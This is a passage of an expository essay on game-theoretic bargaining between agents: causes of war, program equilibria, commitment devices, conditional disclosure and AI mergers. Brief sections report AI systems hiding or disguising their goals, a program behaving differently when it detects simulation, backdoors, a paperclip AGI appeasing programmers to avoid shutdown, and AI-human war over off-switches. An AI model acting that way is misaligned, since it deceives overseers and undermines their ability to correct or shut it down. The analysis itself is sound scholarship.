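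If q is the probability that A is weak, the low offer is worth 76q + 32(1 − q), or 32 + 44q. This is more than 52 when q is above 20/44, or about 0.45. At q = 0.5, B makes the low offer, which gains it only 2 units on average and carries an even chance of a war that destroys 20.

In version 2, B wants only 30 units. The safe offer leaves B with 52, which is more than it can use, so a harder bargain would risk war for no benefit. B never takes that risk, however likely it thinks A is to be weak.

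This protection works only if the side making the offer has modest wants. Suppose A makes the final offer, both agents know that A wins a fight with probability 0.6, and A doesn't know whether B is greedy and wants every unit or is modest and wants only 30. A greedy B will accept 32 units and a modest B will accept 12. Offering 32 leaves A with 68 for certain. Offering 12 leaves A with 88 if B is modest, but leads to a fight worth 48 to A if B is greedy. A makes the low offer when it thinks B is more likely than not to be modest. The two can therefore go to war even though they agree exactly on each side's chance of winning. Fearon makes the same point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.

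Talking may not help, since a weak A can claim to be strong too. Fearon proves that in this kind of final-offer game, announcements that don't directly affect payoffs change neither the offer nor the overall risk of war, as long as the side making the offer doesn't choose at random. A signal such as mobilising troops can be informative if a weak agent would be unwilling to send it. However, the signals that weak agents avoid often carry a real risk of war.

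Sharing hard evidence can also be dangerous. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere claims about these advantages, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have reduced its chances of winning.

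Fearon also gives a reason to doubt that secrets about military strength explain most such disagreements. If they did, leaders who saw an opponent stand firm should sometimes have concluded that the opponent was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, and suggests that limits on human reasoning may matter more. If that is right, augmented agents would avoid some of the wars that people have blundered into, but they would still face B's gamble, which involves no error.

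### What a better procedure can fix

B's gamble in version 1 also depends on its power to make a final offer. If a mediator instead proposed 48 units for A and 52 for B, A would accept, and so would B, because at q = 0.5 it would expect only 44 units from fighting an opponent of unknown strength.

When q is above 5/6, no voluntary procedure can guarantee peace. If a procedure always ends in peace, a weak A must get as much as a strong A, since otherwise the weak one would imitate the strong one. A therefore always gets at least 48, which leaves B with at most 52. But fighting is worth 56q + 32(1 − q) to B, which is more than 52 when q is above 5/6.

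Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove results of this kind that cover every possible bargaining procedure. They use the revelation principle, which holds that any outcome of any bargaining game is also the outcome of some procedure in which the agents report their secrets and have no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this kind can guarantee peace, no bargaining game can. When the agents are unsure only about each other's costs of war, some procedures always keep the peace. When they are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure with voluntary agreements leaves some chance of war.

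The best-known theorem of this type concerns trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one indivisible object and a single possible buyer. Each knows privately what the object is worth to them. They prove that no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, under these conditions:

- The two values are statistically independent, and each could fall anywhere within some range.
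- The two ranges overlap, so that sometimes trade is worthwhile and sometimes it isn't.
- Both traders value money linearly and are indifferent to risk.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose by doing so, and no outsider adds money.

Rational bargainers can still fail to agree because a buyer gains by understating what the object is worth to them, and a seller gains by overstating it. Paying them both to be honest would cost more than they gain from the trade.

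If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In one game that achieves this, both traders name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.50 asks for about 0.58 and a buyer who values it at 0.70 bids 0.55, so a worthwhile trade fails. Across all pairs of values, about 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, and the traders still get about 84% of the possible gains.

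Other work qualifies the theorem. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that traders with private information can still capture at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that traders value money linearly. In a later version, they find that fully efficient trade is possible if the traders are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. An AI system that valued each extra unit of wealth equally, as Dafoe thought possible, would fit the original theorem better than most people do.

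In version 1, unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's market, both agents know from the start that agreement is better than disagreement. A procedure can therefore avoid all waste, but it can't always also divide the units by Nash's rule. Suppose only A knows how much damage it would suffer in a fight, and so whether its fallback is 48 or 40, while B's fallback is 32. Nash's rule would give A 58 units in the first case and 54 in the second. But if claiming a fallback of 48 brings A more units and never leads to a fight, A will claim 48 even when its fallback is 40. A procedure that always reaches agreement must therefore give A the same share on average in both cases.

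*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) shows that this holds much more widely, including when the two fallbacks are correlated, so that B's own fallback gives B some evidence about whether A is telling the truth. The theorem covers two agents who can trade utility along a straight line, as in version 1, when every combination of fallbacks is possible. The result can fail with three agents, or with two agents when the line is bent and each has at least three possible fallbacks. It also fails if the agents tolerate a small chance of disagreement.

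Most of the fairness rules in the previous section give an agent more when its fallback improves, which is why negotiation manuals advise people to improve theirs. In the cases the theorem covers, when fallbacks are secret, a procedure can reward a better fallback only by letting some talks fail.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation does not depend on private information. Suppose A and B know everything about version 1, including that A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. After that rise, fighting will be worth 72 units to A, so B can expect at most 28 from any later agreement. B therefore attacks now, because fighting now is worth 32 units to B.

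Both agents would prefer a permanent division of 60 to 40. A would promise it today but would have no reason to keep the promise later. Fearon stresses that in such a case the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it fears a future attack.

A could try to pay B in advance. In Fearon's longer model, the prize brings benefits in every period and A's chance of winning jumps from p₁ to p₂ after the first. The most A can do in advance is give B the whole of the first period's benefits. B still attacks if

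δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where δ again measures patience and c_B is B's cost of war. With chances of 0.6 and 0.9, the left side is negative whenever δ is below 2/3, so advance payment keeps the peace. As δ approaches 1, the left side approaches 0.3 and the right side approaches 0, and B attacks. In Rubinstein's model patience was harmless, but here it makes war more likely, because one period of generosity can't make up for a permanently worse deal. Agents that care a great deal about the distant future would be especially exposed to this problem.

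An advantage from striking first has a similar effect. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is then worth 60 to A or 44 to B. These add up to more than 100, so no division gives both sides as much as they would expect from attacking first. Fearon doubts that many real wars fit this extreme case. Even the European leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

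A bargain can also undermine itself by shifting power between the parties. One side might refuse a concession that is acceptable in itself because it would help the other side demand more later. In 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. One of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more.

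Fearon notes that the rising side may have reason to limit its own growth or to give away some sources of its power. In earlier centuries, for example, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A might similarly let B grow at the same rate, if B can check that A has done so.

### Is the list of causes complete?

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni extended Fearon's list into a taxonomy of the ways rational agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative.

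| Cause | How it could happen to A and B |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent can't or won't disclose | B makes a low offer to an A that turns out to be strong |
| No means of committing to peace | B attacks before A becomes stronger |
| An indivisible prize and no usable lottery | The 100 units are one holy site |
| A bad equilibrium, though a good one exists | Each attacks because it correctly expects the other to |
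| Miscoordination | A holds out for 60 and B for 50, each wrongly expecting the other to yield |
| Fear that the other punishes cooperation | A attacks because it thinks B would treat a peaceful A even worse |

Incompatible commitments are the most important kind of miscoordination. Clifton considers the fourth and sixth causes unlikely.

The argument for completeness starts with agents who know everything relevant about one another. A theorem shows that if such agents can make conditional commitments (commitments that depend on what the others commit to) and can use shared lotteries, they can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. If every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must lack conditional commitments, shared lotteries or information about one another. If an efficient equilibrium exists but the agents miss it, they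 have either settled on an inefficient equilibrium or failed to reach one.

The argument about lotteries overlaps with the problem of commitment, because a lottery that nobody can enforce is no more use than any other unenforceable promise. Clifton points out that two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless it were somehow bound by the result.

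Clifton claims that the list is exhaustive "except for a few implausible edge cases", but this depends on what counts as rational. Suppose A and B have the same evidence but reason about it differently, so that A puts its own chances of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.6. Fighting then seems worth 64 units to A and 48 to B, a total of 112, and neither has a secret to disclose. Harsanyi's view rules this case out, but Clifton's definition of rationality, maximising expected utility by one's own probabilities, allows it. The case fits the list only if A and B could settle the matter with a simulated war that both trusted and that used few resources, because they would then need only a way to bind themselves to the result.

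The list also treats each agent as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside wars that leaders start because they will enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thinks such wars are very important in practice. An augmented organisation with competing parts could fail to reach agreement for the same reason.

A complete list of causes would still not predict when conflict happens. *War Is in the Error Term* argues against Fearon that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In version 1, for example, the theory predicts that B will gamble on the low offer at q = 0.5, but whether war follows depends on which kind of A it happens to face.

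Clifton treats the agents' preferences separately. Spite, an unforgiving temperament and a taste for risk are all conflict-prone preferences. They shrink the range of acceptable deals and so make every cause in the table more dangerous. The effect is easiest to calculate for a taste for risk. Suppose A and B both like risk, so that the utility of x units is x². In version 1, A would then want at least 62 units for certain instead of fighting, and B would want about 51. These demands add up to more than the 100 units available, so no fixed division can satisfy both. Both would rather hold a lottery for all 100 units, with the same odds as the war, than fight, but again the loser would have to accept the result.

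AI systems could acquire such preferences in training. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system can improve its chances of being selected by hurting a rival, even if this lowers its own score somewhat. Clifton also worries that systems could learn human biases towards conflict that people would reject on reflection.

### Why very capable agents might still fight

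It seems that technology could remove several of these causes. Clifton accepts that AGIs might be much better than people at revealing information and making binding promises, but gives three reasons why they might still fail to agree.

Rational bargainers can still fail to agree because of strategic pressure early on. Building a successor that others can inspect might take time and resources, and an agent that stopped to do this might fall dangerously behind a rival that didn't. Agents might also gain the power to start a war before they gain the power to prevent one. Both reasons apply mainly during a period of transition.

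The remaining reason could be permanent. An advanced civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on too many details to summarise. Others might only be able to predict it by running simulations of many situations, which would take a lot of computation, and even then they might struggle to verify that the civilisation had supplied the real details. Greater intelligence would help the inspector but also make the inspected agent more complicated, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

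In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same framework to a war between AI systems and people. He considers systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, and argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong.

The first reason is disagreement about who would win. The outcome would be hard to predict, because a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory and the two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from. Goldstein recognises that this difficulty alone doesn't lead the two sides to different predictions, so the argument also relies on other claims, such as that AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently and that people may be overconfident.

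Shifts in power, the second cause, give a stronger reason to expect bargaining to fail. AI systems may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, especially if they help to improve themselves. This would resemble the example in which B attacks A before A's chance of winning rises to 0.9. Some of the most important things to bargain over would also change the balance of power directly, as Finland's islands did. AI systems would become stronger if people granted them a right to improve themselves, and weaker if they accepted an off-switch.

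Goldstein's third cause is that a war between humans and AI systems might be hard to contain. Human enemies sometimes limit their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Each side spares the other's cities partly because it has cities of its own. AI systems might have no civilians or territory, and their data centres might be inside human cities, so the two sides would have fewer boundaries to settle on. Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, more trade, political rights for AI systems and a territory of their own.

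Parts of this argument would weaken if both sides were augmented. Two AI systems might think at similar speeds and use similar weapons, and they could agree to spare each other's data centres. Shifts in power would still be a danger, and could become a greater one, since each side might fear the other's next improvement. Goldstein's argument doesn't extend to a conflict where one side is overwhelmingly stronger, because that side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

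A more general reply is that sufficiently rational agents would solve the commitment problem too. An agent that foresees that it will lose out because it cannot make binding promises has a strong reason to acquire that ability. Two such agents could estimate how a war would end, divide the resource accordingly, and build a successor that both trust to enforce the division. On this view, agents that predictably waste 20 units are not fully rational.

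The reply is right that the agents have the motive, but rationality only helps them choose well among the available options, which may not include a binding promise. In version 1, A might find a way to bind itself only after its chance of winning had risen, when it no longer wanted to. Secrets raise a similar difficulty, because an agreement to reveal them is itself a bargain, and merely admitting to a hidden advantage may put a rival on guard. Clifton reports that an efficient equilibrium always exists if agents can disclose their secrets on condition that the other side first binds itself to a particular agreement. Whether augmented agents could avoid these failures therefore depends a great deal on what they can prove to one another and how early.

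## What agents could achieve by inspecting, binding or merging with one another

The philosopher David Gauthier modelled what self-interested agents gain from being able to recognise one another's dispositions. He compared two dispositions to see which would better serve an agent's own goals. A straightforward maximizer always does what serves it best given what others are doing, so it breaks an agreement whenever it would gain by doing so. A constrained maximizer keeps its agreements with anyone it recognises as another constrained maximizer, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would.

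A straightforward maximizer can gain by betraying partners that trust it, but Gauthier argues that partners can choose whom to trust, as Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. If dispositions were fully visible, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and straightforward maximizers would find nobody to betray. Gauthier then considers the more realistic case of "translucent" agents, whose dispositions others can judge imperfectly but better than by guessing.

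Suppose that betraying a partner is worth 1, mutual cooperation is worth 2/3, mutual non-cooperation is worth 1/3, and being betrayed is worth 0. The result depends on three probabilities:

- r is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is a constrained maximizer.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will trust it and be betrayed.

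The expected payoffs are then:

Constrained: 1/3 + rp(2/3 − 1/3) − (1 − r)q(1/3)

Straightforward: 1/3 + rq(1 − 1/3)

Both start from the 1/3 that an agent gets without any cooperation. The constrained maximizer adds what it gains from successful cooperation and subtracts what it loses to betrayal, while the straightforward maximizer adds what it gains by betraying others. The constrained maximizer does better when

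p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p/q must exceed 3. If only a tenth are, it must exceed 11.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximizers, p is 0.6 and q is 0.15, so p/q is 4. Constrained maximizers have an expected payoff of about 0.41, and straightforward maximizers about 0.38. If augmentation makes everyone better at both detection and disguise, raising p to 0.7 and q to 0.25, constrained maximizers recognise each other more often, but p/q falls to 2.8 and straightforward maximizers do slightly better than constrained ones. In this model, augmentation favours cooperation only if detection improves faster than deception.

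Gauthier argued that rational agents must develop the ability to detect insincerity. But agents that plan to betray others have just as much reason to develop the ability to hide it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about coalitions of superintelligences. As each member gets smarter, its partners expect it to find better ways of betraying them, so it uses much of its new ability to change its goals in ways that make it seem trustworthy, whether or not it is.

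The model also takes the mix of dispositions as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, and fails when everyone chooses a disposition strategically. When p/q is 4, for example, an agent does better as a constrained maximizer only if more than a third of the population are constrained maximizers. A population of straightforward maximizers would therefore stay that way, even though everyone would do better if they all changed together.

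Gauthier adds that a constrained maximizer should cooperate only on terms that are nearly fair and efficient. An agent known to accept anything better than no deal would receive offers only slightly better than no deal. In version 1 of the example, A and B both want every unit and fighting is worth 48 to A. If A were such an agent, B could offer it just 49 units. But an agent could use the same reasoning to hold out for more than a fair share.

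An agent may also benefit from acquiring a disposition but not from acting on it later. For example, A may gain today by becoming trustworthy, but once B has done its part, A might still gain by breaking its word. An agent that can bind itself avoids this problem, because by then it can no longer choose to break its word.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a precise model of agents that can bind themselves and inspect one another. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf. The programs read each other's source code and then choose their moves. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

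The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma is:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

In the version of the game described earlier, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If A and B both submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so a single round of the game now has a cooperative equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to work by McAfee in 1984.

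Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium without randomisation in the original game is also an equilibrium in the game between programs. If B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than to do the same.

Matching text is a brittle test. If A's programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) studies programs that instead search for a proof about what the other program will do. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program.

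Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. If the statement "both copies cooperate" had a short enough proof, the copies would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional claim. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that whenever a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. The system can therefore prove that both copies cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that the argument still works when the length of proofs is limited, provided the limit is high enough.

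In another approach, a program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two copies of this program meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating. Every earlier simulation copies that choice, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.01, a player who always defects against this program gets 4 once in a hundred games and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating.

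Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simple versions of this method fail with three players, because each program simulates two others, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. Even with two players, these programs cannot sustain every outcome that text matching can. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, avoid the exponential growth by letting all the programs read a shared random signal, so that they stop simulating at the same time.

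A program that could tell it was being simulated might cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how many layers of simulation it is in, but an augmented agent might work this out from other clues.

Full access to each other's code is an extreme assumption. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a probability distribution over what the other program might be. Their model ranges from full transparency to none, which is the original game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs gradually became more common.

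These results all assume that an agent will run the program it reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this a practical obstacle. A could show B a cooperative program and run a different one, or run the same program on a machine that overrides its output. B would need to inspect A's hardware and everything connected to it, and keep inspecting until the deal was complete. Greater intelligence might help B design such inspections, but A would still have to allow them.

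### Which bargains commitments can support

Agents can make conditional commitments without using computer programs. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the couple face a prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate.

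Some conditional commitments cannot both be kept. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the action that results. An acceptable advertisement must set a definite price for every advertisement the other shop could place.

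The paper then proves that, for any two-player game with a finite number of strategies, some set of commitment devices has equilibria that include every feasible outcome giving each player at least its security level. A player's security level is the most it can get when the other player tries to minimize its payoff. Economists call such results folk theorems because a similar result about repeated games was well known among them before anyone published it. With suitable commitments, players can reach the same range of outcomes without repeating the game. They can also decline to commit and play the original game.

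Part of the proof deals with games in which the players need to randomise together. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Tossing a fair coin to decide who relinquishes would give each player an average of 5. If they instead randomise separately with the same odds, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and each averages at most about 3.1, by fighting with probability 5/8. According to Kalai and colleagues, Tennenholtz's program equilibria fall short of full efficiency. Their own devices let the players run a joint lottery whose odds neither can change alone.

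A folk theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that agents will reach them. In version 1, if the worst either agent can do to the other is fight, every full division that gives A between 48 and 68 units is an equilibrium outcome for some pair of commitments, and so is the fight. The theorem therefore removes one obstacle to an efficient agreement, but it doesn't give A and B a reason to choose the same agreement or a fair one.

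More destructive power widens the range. With the weapon discussed earlier, B can limit A to 38 units. If B commits to using it unless A accepts 40 units, A's best response is to accept. That outcome is now an efficient equilibrium, although without the weapon A would have done better by fighting.

In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) contrasts the folk theorem with a proof that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. If A and B adopted such a protocol, they could avoid wasting anything. But they would still have to agree on which protocol to use, and each might prefer one that gave it a better share.

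Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life. The equilibria hold because an agent that departs from the agreement ends up worse off, which may not always be true in practice. Suppose A wants rainforests and has secretly given most of its resources to a copy of itself with the same goal. B can punish the A that signed the agreement, but this may do little to set back A's goal, because the copy will go on planting trees. People can seldom escape punishment this way, because most care a great deal about what happens to them personally. To deter an agent like A, the punishment has to affect the resources that serve its goal, wherever they are.

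### Revealing secrets on conditions

The commitment folk theorem assumes that the players have no relevant private information. Françoise Forges extended it to players who do in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), but only for outcomes that are also incentive compatible, meaning that no player could do better by pretending to have different private information. This condition makes efficient trade impossible in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

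If agents could prove their private information, others would not need to trust them to report it honestly. But they may have good reasons not to reveal it. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, one country offers to divide a territory with another, whose army may be weak or strong. If the army is strong, the second country would like to prove it, but inspectors would also discover which of two places is vulnerable. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it knew the location, but would not risk one on a guess. A strong second country therefore keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer and the two go to war.

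The proposed solution is a conditional disclosure device, with which the second country reveals its secrets only if the first has already bound itself to a particular division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, every feasible outcome that gives each agent at least its security level can be an equilibrium, even if the outcome is not incentive compatible. The security level now takes into account that an agent who refuses to take part may not know the others' secrets.

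Under the theorem, conditional disclosure can solve a problem from version 1 that no ordinary voluntary procedure could. In that problem, only A knows whether its chance of winning a fight is 0.6 or 0.3, and B thinks A is very probably weak. Both agents could commit in advance to Nash's division. A strong A would then prove its strength and get 58 units, and a weak A would reveal its weakness and get 34. A weak A would accept this because refusing would lead to a fight worth only 24 units to it. In either case, B would get 10 units more than from fighting.

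The result depends on strong assumptions:

- Agents can prove what they disclose, so nobody can present false evidence.
- Each agent's device can inspect the others' devices and respond to them.
- The agents start with the same probabilities for what each other's secrets might be, and can all see a trustworthy random signal.
- Agents can bind themselves to punish anyone who departs from the agreement.

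DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a program that implements the theorem without requiring the other programs to match it exactly. It simulates the others to check that they will disclose their secrets and keep to the agreement. To stop the simulations going on forever, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, which lets others exploit it slightly. If it cooperates unconditionally with probability 0.01 at each step, anyone who departs from the agreement can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

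An agent's source code may also contain its secrets. If B reads A's code to check A's commitments, B may learn how strong A is before committing to anything. Clifton suggested using copies as inspectors. One solution is to put these copies in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out information that another agent has refused to disclose. Alternatively, agents might keep the code for their strategy separate from their private information.

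Both solutions assume that the agents can understand each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained AI systems could do this unless their developers deliberately coordinated, since a neural network's commitments may be implicit in a huge number of parameters. The agents must also aim for compatible agreements. If A's device is set to accept no less than 60 units for A, and B's no less than 50 for B, the agents may still fight even if both are fully transparent, although safe Pareto improvements might make the failure less harmful.

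### Trading or merging

Instead of having to keep a bargain, two agents could merge into one. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with the choice facing two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that private information will make them miss some opportunities. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but face higher agency costs, because managers and employees have interests of their own.

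Dai argues that AI systems could merge without these continuing agency costs. They would build a new AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving which source code an existing AI is running. A new system can be simple and open from the start, whereas an existing one may have hidden parts its owner wants to protect.

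Some problems of trust would remain even if the agents built the successor. An inspector could miss the kind of subtle backdoor that worries Dafoe, and A might hold back some assets or a copy of itself. The agents would also need to time the transfer carefully, because if A hands over everything first, B may decide to keep what it has.

Agents that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. Dai suggests that a trusted third party could check that they had all done this. Such groups might keep combining until only two were left, with no outsider to supervise the final step. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip-making AGI gives equal weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't turn it off. It later worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to switch its goals back. An agent's partners will find such a mechanism at least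 as hard to rule out as the agent itself does.

LessWrong's *Values handshakes* defines a values handshake as a merger in which superintelligences combine their values according to their strength. In an example by the writer Scott Alexander, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks. Both know the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They therefore replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. This avoids the destruction of a war and lets them present a united front to any third party.

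The successor can also put each resource to its best use without further trading. Suppose two regions contain 50 units of material each. A unit from the first region makes two paperclips or one thumbtack, and a unit from the second makes one paperclip or two thumbtacks. Splitting each region equally would give 75 paperclips and 75 thumbtacks. The successor could make 100 of each.

But weighting the utility functions 60-40 does not necessarily produce a 60-40 mix of products. In version 1, that weighting would give A everything, as the utilitarian rule did. In the example with two regions, it would produce 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, as equal weights would. If A and B want a particular division, they may have to write it into the successor directly or use a lottery.

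Merging also requires goals that the agents can state. Dai acknowledges that the proposal seems to assume that an intelligent agent is essentially an optimiser, a view Dai had previously argued against. An agent might care about answering a philosophical question without being able to specify in advance what would count as an answer. Dai suggests that the agent could settle such questions before merging. That would be little help to agents that need an agreement now, or whose values are still changing.

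### Merging when the agents disagree about the facts

Dai proposed that agents with different beliefs build a successor by averaging their beliefs as well as their utility functions. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that this kind of averaging can give up gains that both agents expect.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. The cake will look either red or green to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, while Bob thinks green is 90% likely. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet. If the robot averaged their beliefs, it would treat red and green as equally likely and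 halve the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake given to one person is worth only 30.

Critch proves that a jointly owned machine's policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses actions that maximise

w₁P₁E₁(U₁) + w₂P₂E₂(U₂)

Here P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. E₁(U₁) is the first party's expected utility under those beliefs. The other terms are defined the same way for the second party. The machine evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and over time gives more weight to the party whose predictions prove more accurate.

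In the cake example, the parties start with equal weights. After the robot sees red, the weights shift to a ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 in Alice's favor. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while halving it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, so Alice gets the whole cake.

Small differences in forecasting accuracy can shift the weights quickly. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and, on each of ten days, A assigned a probability of 0.8 to what happened while B assigned it 0.6. The ratio of their weights becomes (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1. A now has almost 95% of the weight, even though B's forecasts were also better than a coin toss.

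B agreed to this policy because B expected to make the better forecasts. After ten days, B would probably want to cancel the agreement, so it would last only if B could no longer cancel it. The efficient merger therefore needs a stronger commitment than a merger with fixed weights, under which B would have had less to regret.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. On Harsanyi's view, rational agents would still disagree only if they had different information, and in that case they might do better to share it. Critch suggests that one party might give up some influence over the machine in exchange for the other's information. If augmented agents came to agree about the facts, they would have nothing left to bet on, and the efficient policy would return to fixed weights.

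Efficiency alone doesn't determine the starting weights. As Critch points out, a machine that serves only the first party is Pareto-efficient, but the second party would not agree to build it. The weights must give both parties at least as much as they could get without a deal, so each has a reason to exaggerate its fallback. If the machine has to learn their beliefs and goals from what they tell it, they may misrepresent those too. Unless A and B can verify each other's claims before they merge, the same private information that can make trade inefficient can also prevent a merger.

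## Incompatible commitments and ways to limit the damage

Binding promises let agents escape the prisoner's dilemma, but they also let agents commit to incompatible demands. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. In version 1 of the example, where A and B both want every unit, suppose A irrevocably commits to taking 66 of the 100 units. B's best reply is to accept the remaining 34, because fighting is worth only 32 to B. But B could instead commit to taking 50, and A's best reply would be to accept the other 50, because fighting is worth only 48 to A. If both commit, they fight, although each would have done better by accepting the other's demand.

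In 1982 Vincent Crawford, another economist, built a model in which rational bargainers run this risk knowingly, because they try to commit before they know how hard it will be to back down. In a simplified version, two agents split 20 units of gains equally if neither commits. Each can try to commit to a demand that leaves the other only 2 units, and each attempt holds with probability q. If both attempts hold, the agents fight and gain nothing. When the other agent doesn't try, trying raises an agent's average gain from 10 units to 10 + 8q. When the other does try, an agent averages 10(1 − q²) by trying and 10 − 8q by holding back. Trying is better in both cases as long as q is below 0.8, so both agents try, and they fight with probability q².

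If q rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the chance of a fight rises from 4% to 49%, and each agent's average gain falls from 9.6 units to 5.1. When q is above 0.8, the game becomes chicken, in which each agent wants to be the only one to commit. A partial improvement in agents' ability to commit can therefore leave them all worse off, as Clifton warned.

### Committing before thinking

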